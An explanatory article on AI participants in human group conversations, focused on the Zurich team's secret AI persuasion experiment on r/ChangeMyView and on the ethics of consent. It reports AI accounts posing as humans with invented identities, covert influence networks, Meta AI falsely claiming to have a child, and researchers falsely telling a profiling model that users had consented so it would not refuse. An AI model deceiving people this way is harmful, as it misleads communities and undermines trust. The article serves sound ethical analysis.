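# AI systems that take part in human group communication and influence beliefs

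## How AI systems take part in group conversations

AI systems now take part in conversations between people in forums, comment threads and messaging groups. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce fluent replies. People usually use them in private chats. In a group, the model writes for an audience, most of whom have not asked it anything.

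An AI participant is any AI system that posts or speaks in a human group's own conversation, whether or not the members know it is a machine. Its operator is the person or organisation that deploys it and sets its aim. Its persona is the identity it presents, including any job, background or experience it claims. The persona can be very different from the operator. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuses of the company's Claude models, traces about 70 invented local newsrooms, each with a matching account on the social network X, to one advertising agency in France.

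### Forms of participation

The oldest form is the hidden AI account that passes for a person. In 2020 an account named thegentlemetre spent more than a week answering questions on r/AskReddit, a section of the discussion site Reddit with over 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that it posted about once a minute, which led the writer Philip Winston to look closer and recognise the style of GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. Later operators, including University of Zurich researchers, took more care. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) recounts that the researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on the debate forum r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. An AI can also impersonate a real person. In one case that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, the operators had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an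 activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI.

Users can also summon an assistant into a public thread. On X, anyone can tag Grok, xAI's assistant, under a post, and its answer appears publicly in the thread. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 such exchanges from March to May 2025, the first months of the feature. Four in five requests were replies inside an existing thread, more than half sought information or a check on a claim, and the median response time was under three minutes. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival assistant, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. In these cases, one user brings the assistant into the conversation, and the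 author of the disputed post and the other people in the thread have no say.

In a third arrangement, the AI is an ongoing member of the group under its own name. In November 2025 OpenAI began a trial of group chats in ChatGPT, which Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) describes as open to up to 20 users in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan. OpenAI trained the model to follow the conversation and judge when to reply, so users didn't have to address it each time. The trial has ended, and OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives 9 July 2026 as the start of the wind-down. A labelled AI can also moderate a group, for example by summarising a long argument or removing posts that break the rules, which gives it some power over what the others see.

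AI systems can make false claims in group conversations even when they are labelled as AI. In April 2024 a parent in a private Facebook group asked about New York City schools for children who are both gifted and disabled. The top-ranked reply came from an account labelled "Meta AI", which claimed to have such a child in the city's programme. 404 Media's *Facebook’s AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* reports that the chatbot later apologised and said it had no children. Discover Magazine describes a similar case near Boston, in which an AI chatbot offered members of a swapping group a "gently used" camera that did not exist.

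Finally, one operator can run several accounts together. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, trained a model on posts from the anonymous message board 4chan and used it to post there. Fortune (2022) reported that after a first trial he added nine more bots, which made 15,000 posts in 24 hours. The AI safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner accused Kilcher of experimenting on people "without informing users, without consent or oversight". By 2026 the practice had become a commercial service. Anthropic found an Istanbul technology company selling access to a platform with about a thousand fake X accounts, aimed at Malaysian voters. It also found a Kenyan operator who ordered political posts in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comment. There was no sign that either operation reached a real audience. But Anthropic often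 catches such schemes while their operators are still building them, so its cases are weak evidence of what a finished network can do.

### A cycle lane in four versions

These forms are easier to compare when the dispute stays the same. Suppose a town has an online forum where residents are arguing over a plan for a cycle lane on the high street. The lane would take away 40 parking spaces. A local cycling group wants it built and brings in AI to help, in one of four ways:

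- (a) A hidden account posts as "Helen", a nurse who gave up cycling to work after a van knocked her down. Helen does not exist, and neither does the accident.
- (b) An account carrying an AI label argues for the lane, because the cycling group has told it to.
- (c) An account carrying an AI label reads the thread and adds arguments that nobody has made yet, from all sides, including the shopkeepers' case against the lane.
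- (d) Five accounts, all run by the cycling group, post as separate residents and agree with one another that the lane is a good idea.

The forum's members might have agreed beforehand to any of these, or none. The facts the accounts cite about traffic and trade might also be accurate in all four.

### What a group adds to a one-to-one chat

In a private chat, the only person whose beliefs might change is the one typing, but a forum also has bystanders. Someone who opens the cycle-lane thread to find out when roadworks begin will read Helen's story without having asked anyone for an opinion. The size of this silent audience varies a great deal. In the sample that Bobek and colleagues studied, the median Grok answer drew 44 impressions (displays on a screen) and no likes or replies. They conclude that the answers mostly serve the person who asked. Still, 44 impressions is more than an answer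 in a private chat would get, and half of the answers drew more.

The conversation also leaves a record. Wack and Warren could collect 47,899 requests made to Grok in January and February 2026 because the requests were public. Each showed what a user had doubted, and most also showed Grok's reply. Most of the record lasts, but by August 11.5 percent of the questioned posts had gone offline. A resident who joins a town forum in May can read what an AI participant wrote in March and take it as something the town has already established.

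Groups also develop a shared vocabulary. If the labelled AI in version (c) sums up the plan as "the parking cut" and people adopt the phrase, it will shape posts by residents who never saw the summary. Calling the plan "the safety scheme" would instead tilt the discussion in its favour. This effect is hard to measure because people constantly pick up phrases from each other and rarely remember where they got them.

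AI systems can also influence people's beliefs about what others believe. A resident who likes the lane may keep quiet because they think nearly all their neighbours oppose it. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that people misjudge how common a view is, and that governments exploit this through "astroturfing", paying or directing people to post in bulk so that a position looks popular. Automation makes this much cheaper. When one operator's accounts create the appearance of wide agreement, as in version (d), the result is a synthetic consensus. It can mislead residents about what the town thinks even if no post contains a false statement about the lane.

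### Why agreement moves people

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated a participant among several people who were secretly working for him. Each person in turn said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People working alone almost never got this wrong. But on certain rounds Asch's helpers all gave the same wrong answer, and participants gave it too about a third of the time. Roughly three quarters did so at least once. When just one helper answered correctly, participants went along with the others much less often.

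Some of Asch's participants later said they had begun to doubt their own eyes, while others said they had seen the right answer but did not want to stand out. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard called the first motive informational influence, which means accepting what others say as evidence about how things are, and the second normative influence, which means going along with others to fit in or avoid disapproval. Psychologists still use both terms. A person can feel both motives at once, and the behaviour they produce looks the same from the outside.

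Informational influence is often sensible. If five neighbours have each watched the high street and judged the lane safe, their agreement is evidence that it is safe, because they could have disagreed. If each neighbour is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of the five will be right about 68 percent of the time. But if five accounts all repeat the output of one model that is right 60 percent of the time, together they are still right 60 percent of the time, the same as one account. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* that each person in a human group is a distinct source of knowledge, whereas anyone can set up many AI agents on the same data, so the number of agents has no bearing on whether they are right.

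It is more doubtful that AI agents exert normative influence. Song and colleagues note that they lack much of what gives human groups influence over their members, such as empathy and authority. Experiments with several agents have begun to test whether people feel pressure from software they know to be software. The doubt applies only when people know the agents are machines, since a resident who mistakes five AI-run accounts for five neighbours has the usual reasons to care what they think.

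### Working definitions

Burtell and Woodside define AI persuasion as an AI system changing what its users believe. They deliberately don't require intent, because a system can change beliefs without its designers wanting it to. For groups, the word "users" is too narrow, because changes in bystanders' beliefs count too. The definition also covers both good and bad influence, so ethical arguments need more precise terms.

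Rational persuasion is changing a belief by offering reasons that the listener can inspect and reject. A link to a traffic survey meets this standard if the survey is real. A verdict without support hardly does, and such verdicts are common. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's reasoning, though philosophers disagree about the exact test. Deception is leading someone to believe something that the deceiver knows to be false, whether through a statement, a persona or a staged scene. The reply in the parents' group on Facebook is hard to classify under this definition because it was false, but nobody at Meta seems to have intended anyone to believe that the child existed.

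Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs by judging the reasons for themselves. People can lose some of it even when nobody lies to them, for instance when one participant posts so fast in a thread that the others don't have time to weigh the messages.

Disclosure means telling members that a participant is an AI. Reddit now labels permitted automated accounts "[App]", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Fuller disclosure would also name the operator, its aim and any other accounts acting with it. In version (b), that would mean adding that the cycling group wants the lane and has instructed the AI to argue for it.

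### How researchers measure a change of belief

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how far they agree with a statement, from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this with British policy questions in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, averaging three such ratings for each person. They compared the results with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The control group matters because opinions drift and people answer a little differently the second time they see a question.

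In the cycle lane example, 200 of 400 residents read a thread that includes an AI participant, and the other 200 read the same thread without it. Average support rises from 48 to 57 in the first group and from 48 to 50 in the control group, so the effect is 9 minus 2, or 7 percentage points. For comparison, ordinary members of the public whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited as persuaders moved their partners by 4.7 points on average.

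The seven-point shift is an average. It would be the same if all 200 readers shifted by seven points or if 28 of them shifted by 50 and the rest did not shift at all, so it does not mean that 7 percent of residents changed sides.

Other studies use scales of one to five or one to seven, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely opinions spread around the average. If it is 28 points in the town, an effect of 7 points equals 0.25 standard deviations, which a reader can compare with a result from a study that used a different scale. But the converted effect also depends on the spread of opinions, so the same 7 points would equal 0.5 standard deviations in a town where opinions were half as spread out.

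A third measure comes from r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. An account that writes 200 comments and collects 18 deltas has a rate of 9 percent. Deltas are useful because they come from real arguments rather than surveys. They do not show how much a view changed or whether the change lasted, and they come from people who had invited others to challenge their opinion. Readers who change their minds silently award no delta, so a researcher would have to survey them to count them. To detect a synthetic consensus, the survey would also have to ask bystanders what share of their community they think supports the view.

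## The secret AI experiment on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

The experiment on r/ChangeMyView (CMV) is the best-documented case of hidden AI participants in a real community. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies to members' opinions without the members' knowledge. The team counted how many replies won a delta, which members award to replies that change their view. Many of the replies included an invented life story, and some drew on a profile of the person they were answering.

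The forum had about 3.8 million members. Its rules require every direct reply to challenge at least part of the original post. They also ban undisclosed AI content.

### The ethics review

In April 2024 the University of Zurich's Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political arguments about values. Only one of the project's four studies, the one on Reddit, involved chatbots. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee's advice is not legally binding. The researchers then broke the forum's rule on AI and told neither members nor moderators until they had finished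 collecting data.

The researchers also changed the plan. The forum's moderators say that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones during the experiment without consulting it again. The switch probably came earlier, because Simon Sharwood of The Register reported that the plan the researchers registered publicly in November 2024 already included replies tailored to users' personal traits and replies from a model trained on the forum's past comments.

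### How the system produced a reply

The researchers described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they circulated without their names. For each new post on the forum, the system worked as follows:

1. A language model with web search screened out posts that called for knowledge of events after December 2023, because one of the models writing the replies had learned nothing later than that.
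2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, while keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across them.
3. If the post fell into the personalised condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The system drafted 16 candidate replies. In the generic condition the models saw only the post, and in the personalised condition they also saw the profile. Both conditions used a mix of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The "community aligned" condition used only GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained further on past comments that won deltas.
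5. Another model acted as judge. It compared the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes and never less than 10.

A team member read the comments to make sure that none was harmful. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions to the profiling model. In them, the researchers falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data" and told the model that it need not worry about ethics or privacy, presumably to stop it from refusing.

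The researchers launched 34 accounts, but 21 became useless because of shadow bans, which let an account keep posting while hiding its posts from everyone else. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports the researchers' figures that the bans came within two weeks and that the 13 remaining accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be their combined output, since 15 a day over four months comes to about 1,800. The researchers called it negligible beside the forum's 7,000 posts a day, of which it is about 0.2 percent, but each of their comments went to someone who had just asked for counterarguments.

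### The reported results

The researchers reported that all three kinds of reply succeeded at three to six times the rate of human comments.

| Type of comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
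| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The last two columns compare each AI condition with the success rates of individual people. "Regular users" had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and "experts" had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. These columns matter because the human average includes many quick remarks by people who weren't trying very hard. Experts do try, but the generic replies had a higher success rate than about 96 percent of them.

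Profiling the users seems to have made the replies very little more persuasive. The personalised replies beat the generic ones, which drew only on the post itself, by about one percentage point, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

The weaker result for the community-aligned replies is harder to interpret. Training on winning comments may have made the model worse at arguing, perhaps because it picked up the habits of ordinary commenters. But this condition also used one model, while the others used three, so the tournament judge had less variety to choose from. The moderators made a similar complaint about the use of several models for different parts of the study.

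### Why the counts differ

Reports of the experiment differ on the number of comments. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, while the moderators reported about 1,700 comments. The archive that the moderators later released, with Reddit's permission, contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The percentages in the extended abstract are based on only 478 observations.

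These figures describe different sets of comments. The researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running. By then they had commented on 1,061 posts, but they excluded the 583 (55 percent) that were later deleted. The Decoder's figure looks like a total for the whole experiment. The archive probably contains what Reddit and the moderators could still recover, although it is not an exact subset, since its statistics list five subreddits (Reddit forums), not just r/ChangeMyView. The missing account may have no comments in the archive.

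The delta counts fit this reading. According to public reports, each account earned between 6 and 12 deltas. If the 13 surviving accounts earned all 137 deltas, the average would be 10.5.

The success rate depends on which comments are counted. Dividing 137 deltas by all 1,783 comments gives 7.7 percent, about half the average across the three conditions in the abstract. This figure is probably too low, because some of the comments could not earn a delta after a shadow ban hid them or the post disappeared. But the abstract's rates may be too high. People who find the replies unconvincing may be more likely to delete their post and leave, and excluding those posts would overstate the AI's success. The researchers do not say whether they also excluded deleted posts when they calculated the human rate. Even 7.7 percent is almost three times the human rate, so the AI accounts probably did outperform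 the average commenter, but the sixfold figure is much less certain.

### Problems with the measurement

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, so comparisons among those conditions are experimental, but the comparison with humans is observational. People choose which posts to answer and when, while the AI accounts answered posts that had passed a filter, usually within minutes. The researchers report that the result held when they adjusted for reply speed, topic and the post's readability. They also credited a human comment if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, which favoured the humans. However, each AI comment was the one the judge rated best of 16 drafts. The results are therefore evidence about the whole system for producing replies, and a single model answering once might do worse.

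A delta can also mark a small change of view. In a discussion that the researchers use as an example, a poster who wants higher salaries for teachers of subjects with shortages gives one commenter a delta for raising "factors that I previously ignored", but shows no sign of having given up the idea. The count also leaves out posters who changed their minds but never awarded a delta.

*We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, criticises the researchers for not controlling for bots, trolls or deleted posts. Bots may therefore have awarded some of the deltas that the AI comments received. They would also have affected the rate at which human commenters earned deltas, so it is hard to tell which way this would push the comparison.

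The researchers also reported that no user ever raised a concern that AI had written their comments, and they took this as a sign that AI-run accounts could blend into a community. But some users may have had suspicions and kept them to themselves. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they reassured members that discussing the fake accounts in that thread would not break the forum's Rule 3, which suggests that members were wary of making such accusations in ordinary threads. A Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, though it had not realised that they belonged to a research project. This is consistent with the early bans of 21 of the 34 accounts.

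Nobody outside the team can settle these questions, because the researchers never published the study and the released archive does not show which condition each comment belonged to.

### Invented identities in the comments

The researchers do not mention in their extended abstract that the accounts claimed to be particular kinds of people. Others discovered this by reading the comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that wrote "as a Black man" while criticising the Black Lives Matter movement, and another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. A third, in a thread about sexual violence against men, claimed to have survived statutory rape at 15 and described the woman responsible. The moderators also found a supposed trauma counsellor and a supposed patient who had received poor care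 in a foreign hospital. These personas work like Helen, the invented nurse in the cycle-lane example, whose accident gives her a standing in the argument that a traffic survey would not.

In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed analyzed all 1,532 archived comments. They found that 42.9 percent "adopted" an identity, meaning that the writer claimed in the first person to have some background, job or formative experience. They also found that 46.1 percent "targeted" identity by referring to characteristics of the other person, such as their age, religion or politics. In total, 67.2 percent of the comments did at least one of these, and about 22 percent did both.

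Jaidka and Ahmed also recorded which kinds of authority each comment relied on. Outside sources, such as laws or research reports, appeared in 74.8 percent of comments, claimed personal experience in 64.7 percent, and claimed formal qualifications in only 3.9 percent. The researchers did not check whether the outside sources were real or accurately described.

A further set of labels covered mental shortcuts that can lead people to wrong conclusions. Of the comments, 43.8 percent were labelled as using the availability heuristic, in which a vivid case stands in for evidence about how common something is. One account, for example, defended ordinary people's political judgement by falsely claiming to have met construction workers who explain social issues better than most political analysts. Readers have no way to check such a claim.

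### How reliable the labels are

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, assigned all of these labels. Jaidka and Ahmed checked them to different degrees:

- For the identity labels, they reviewed 50 positive and 50 negative cases and found no systematic errors, but they report no measure of agreement.
- For the authority labels, they relied on an earlier study that had validated the same scheme in the same domain, and they report no separate check on this archive. The 64.7 percent figure for personal experience therefore has the thinnest support.
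- For the mental shortcuts, two people judged 400 of the model's labels. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.835, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. The model's agreement with them was 0.895 and 0.920. But the researchers had used the same 400 cases to improve the model's instructions, so they treat its scores as an upper limit.

The model also seems to have applied the "targeting" label more broadly than its definition. In one published example, a comment on the alliance between Europe and the United States, it marked the words "American tourists", "Europeans" and "Americans". Those are the groups under discussion, and the comment would probably have mentioned them no matter who had written the post. The 46.1 percent figure therefore likely overstates how often the accounts made an argument personal, and the combined 67.2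 percent has the same problem. The 42.9 percent for adopted identities is a better guide to how often the accounts posed as someone.

Jaidka and Ahmed report that human comments on the forum are quite different from the AI comments. Most human counterarguments contain no claim to authority, and people who make one cite their own experience more often than outside sources. People also agree and disagree about equally often, whereas 93.3 percent of the AI comments contained some disagreement and 72.6 percent contained some agreement. However, the human figures come from earlier studies of r/ChangeMyView, not from replies in the same threads. Some of the difference may come from the topics or the kind of comment in each sample, since the forum's rules require a direct reply to disagree with something. Jaidka and Ahmed name a comparison within the same threads as a priority for future work.

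The researchers also did not test whether comments with an invented identity won more deltas than the rest. The AI accounts may have succeeded because of their arguments, their false biographies or both, and the published evidence does not show which.

### Disclosure and aftermath

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They sent a draft of their results and a list of accounts, admitted breaking the rule on AI and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules", and that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

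The moderators complained to the university and asked it to advise against publication, review how the study had gained approval, apologise publicly and require researchers to get moderators' permission before any similar work. The ethics commission replied that it had issued the principal investigator with a formal warning and would in future coordinate with communities before such experiments. It said it had no legal power to prevent publication and did not think publication should be prevented. The university wrote that the project "yields important insights" and that the risks, including trauma, were minimal.

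On 26 April, the CMV Mod Team (2025) told members about the experiment in a forum post, *META*. They wrote that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked, and described the forum as "a decidedly human space". They also disputed that the study had produced new knowledge. They pointed out that OpenAI had recently tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without involving anyone who had not consented. The moderators locked the comments of the 13 remaining accounts but left them up so that members could read them in context.

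Although the moderators objected to this experiment, one said in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first, and listed studies in which the forum had taken part. In the same report, Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust.

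Two days after the moderators' post, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said the company had banned all the accounts, and he announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reported that by late May Reddit was also increasing its efforts to verify that users are human.

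The researchers at first defended themselves in the forum. They said that earlier studies had often used paid volunteers in artificial settings, and that an experiment with consent could not show how people behave when they don't know someone is trying to persuade them, as would be the case with a malicious operator. Within days they decided not to publish. They then offered the community a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told The Washington Post that the experiment had left him feeling violated, but he also said he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the challenge that AI poses.

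It remained unclear who was responsible. The researchers wrote in their abstract that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university later told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study, so the researchers alone were responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation, because she first had to determine whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

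## The view that the community must agree first

On this view, an operator may bring an AI participant into a group only if the group has agreed to it. Without that agreement, the operator acts wrongly even if the AI argues well and gets its facts right. If the town forum in the cycle-lane example bans AI, the operator wrongs the residents even in version (c), where the AI is labelled and adds arguments from all sides.

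### The case for asking first

People who join a forum accept its rules and expect others to do the same. Someone who posts a half-formed opinion on CMV takes a small risk, because strangers will attack it, and the rules make that risk acceptable. The moderators told members that "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Another moderator told Retraction Watch that the Zurich researchers had crossed a line by manipulating members instead of only observing them.

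A group also has some authority over who takes part in it. A chess club can ban computer help without showing that it does any harm, even though the computer's moves are legal and better than the members' own, because the members meet to play each other. This authority is weaker where people cannot easily go elsewhere. Anyone who wants to debate with an AI can do so outside CMV, but a town's only forum has less right to shut out a source of information that many residents want. Even there, a ban is a fairly small burden on the cycling group, since its members can still post for themselves.

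An uninvited machine also uses up other people's trust and time. Residents believe Helen's story about the van because neighbours are usually truthful about such things, and the operator did nothing to earn that belief. A reader commenting at Retraction Watch compared the experiment to doing research in someone else's shop, and damaging the owner's customer relations, because opening your own shop would be too hard. In Community Signal's podcast interview *University of Zurich researchers conducted an AI persuasion experiment*, the moderator Logan MacGregor said the volunteers needed several days to understand what had happened and about a week to agree on a response. MacGregor had noticed one of the accounts before he became a moderator and had taken it for a foreign influence campaign. He later felt guilty that he had not reported it.

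### Dennett's argument against "counterfeit people"

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length. He wanted the law to ban creating "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that pass for humans, and "passing along" such fakes, as it does with forged banknotes. He argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls counterfeit people can exploit the public's fears and anxieties to win support for policies that leave people open to further manipulation. He expected enormous damage to trust even if people learn to spot the fakes. Dennett proposed a watermark that phones and computers would detect, modelled on the pattern that protects most currencies, with severe penalties for removing it.

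The comparison with money explains why a group's permission might not be enough. A shopkeeper who knowingly accepts a forged note and spends it harms everyone who relies on the currency. Likewise, if one forum lets AI pose as people, its members may grow suspicious on other forums that never agreed to this. But a labelled AI is not a counterfeit person, so Dennett's argument counts against Helen in version (a) and the five false residents in version (d), but not against the labelled AI in (b) and (c). To exclude the labelled AI, a forum has to rely on its authority over who takes part.

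Some readers of Daily Nous thought the essay conflicted with Dennett's earlier work. He had long held that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict its behaviour, so a convincing AI might seem to count as a real person. Others replied that he had never equated having beliefs with being a person. That reply seems right, since Helen would still be a fake neighbour even if the software behind her had beliefs.

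### Who can agree to what

Consent can come from the person the AI addresses, from bystanders, from moderators or a vote, or through a platform's terms. An operator may have one of these kinds of consent but not the others.

People need to agree separately to argue with a machine and to let it use their personal information, because a CMV member might welcome a debate with an AI but refuse to let it guess their politics from their last 100 posts. The Belmont Report, a 1979 US statement of principles for research on people, sets the usual standard for consent. As Trott summarises it in *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, people must have the relevant information, understand it and be free from unjustifiable pressure. One person's agreement does not cover anyone else in the thread, so a user who tags Grok under a stranger's post cannot consent for the stranger.

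Bystanders can each agree to read AI posts, but an operator could hardly ask them all. MacGregor could not say how many people had seen the Zurich comments. A notice at the top of a thread and a setting that hides AI posts would let readers choose, and someone who reads on after a clear notice has consented to some extent. Without a notice, readers' silence is not consent, because they do not know there is anything to refuse. People who never open the thread can also have an interest in what is posted there. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) lists the marginalised groups that the AI impersonated among those wronged. A vote on CMV could not have given permission on behalf of Black people elsewhere whose opinions the AI claimed to share when it posed as a Black man.

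Moderators or a vote of members can allow an AI into the group and set conditions, such as a label, a posting limit or a list of permitted topics, but they cannot consent for individual members. CMV's moderators could have approved the Zurich study and suspended their rule on AI, but the researchers would still have needed each member's permission to profile them or tell them false stories of abuse.

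Accepting a platform's terms authorises the least. It may allow a company to use posts as data, but it is poor evidence that anyone has agreed to persuasion, since few people read the terms. In 2012 Facebook spent a week altering what some users saw, to test whether its emotional tone affected their own posts. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, recall that the study covered more than 689,000 people's feeds and caused an uproar, although some argued that it complied with Facebook's data policy. Straub, in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, reports that nearly 40 percent of users value transparency more than anything else about a social media experiment, including its purpose. The Zurich team could not appeal to Reddit's terms. 404 Media reported that the company's chief legal officer told users its user agreement prohibited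 the experiment.

### Does asking for a challenge count as consent?

CMV is a hard case for this view because its members ask strangers to try to change the members' minds. The Zurich researchers relied on this when they described the forum as "an ethical scenario" for testing persuasion. A poster invites objections from anyone, knows that the people replying use pseudonyms, and can ignore a bad argument. One reader at Retraction Watch asked why it should matter who wrote the words if they had the effect.

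But an invitation has limits. A boxer who steps into the ring agrees to be punched by an opponent who follows the rules, not by one with a loaded glove. Still, a poster's objection isn't enough to set a limit. Some posters would rather not hear from supporters of the other political party, yet a commenter who doesn't mention their vote does nothing wrong. Undisclosed AI is different because CMV had a published rule against it, which members could rely on when they posted, whereas no rule required commenters to disclose how they voted.

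By this test, the invitation covered counterarguments from human strangers, including weak and one-sided ones. It did not cover hidden AI, the profiling of a poster's history, or a false claim to have survived rape, which would have been a betrayal even if a person had typed it. Labelled AI is a closer case, because the rule, as The Washington Post describes it, bans only undisclosed AI. A poster can see that a labelled reply comes from an AI and ignore it, so the invitation plausibly covers labelled AI unless the moderators have decided otherwise.

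The consent view is weaker where a forum has no rule on AI, because consent then depends on what people there ordinarily expect, and expectations change as people meet more bots. Another Retraction Watch reader already thought that the members' trust was "misplaced to begin with". If everyone came to assume that half of all replies were AI, posting there would start to look like acceptance, even though operators had caused that assumption by ignoring people's wishes. A written rule protects members better because its meaning stays the same however many operators break it.

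### The research-ethics rules on deception

Researchers have rules for studies that would fail if the subjects knew about them. Shilton (2021), in *Emerging Ethics Norms in Social Media Research*, explains that US review boards usually take respect for persons, one of the Belmont principles, to require informed consent when researchers collect private data. The US federal regulations, called the Common Rule, allow a board to waive consent. The main conditions are:

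- The study poses minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations.
- The researchers could not practicably carry out the study without the waiver.
- The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researchers tell the subjects the relevant facts afterwards, which is called debriefing.

These rules did not bind the Zurich team, but they are a useful test of its defence.

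The university called the risks minimal. By MacGregor's account, the researchers reasoned that people see comments like theirs online all the time. This is a fair point about most of the comments, such as those on pit bulls or on living with one's parents. It is much less convincing for an invented trauma counsellor, whom a reader with a history of abuse might take seriously. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst also holds, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), that researchers must tell participants about even small risks, because people who take part in a study provide a service.

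The minimal-risk standard also concerns individuals, so a review board that applies it can miss harm to a group. The blogger zentavious cites a study in which University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who develop the Linux operating system. The university's review board exempted the study because its target was a community, and the university has only recently repaired its relationship with the volunteers. MacGregor argues that the Zurich team made a similar mistake by looking for trauma in individual readers and overlooking the forum. The *Menlo Report*, which adapts the Belmont principles to research on information technology, comes closer to covering such harm. It adds respect for law and the public interest, and includes guidance that researchers should identify everyone with a stake in their work.

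The researchers' best argument was that consent was impracticable in a study of hidden AI, but they could have asked the moderators without warning any individual poster. The moderators would have refused, and, as a reader at Retraction Watch wrote, expecting a refusal is never an acceptable reason not to ask. The same reader suggested a way to ask, based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's work on secrecy. A government cannot ask citizens to approve a particular war plan without revealing it, but it can ask whether they accept secret war plans in general. Researchers could likewise ask a forum whether it would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research, without saying when they would appear or which accounts would post them.

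The team did intend to debrief people. According to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), they asked the moderators to let them tell the forum about the experiment, and the hostile reaction surprised them. Debriefing can let people withdraw their data. It also acts as a check on researchers, which is partly why the political scientist Scott Desposato recommends it, as *Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface* notes. On CMV, members learned of the study from a general announcement, which anyone who had left the forum would have missed. When MacGregor gave his interview, it was still unclear whether anyone would individually contact the people who had talked to the accounts.

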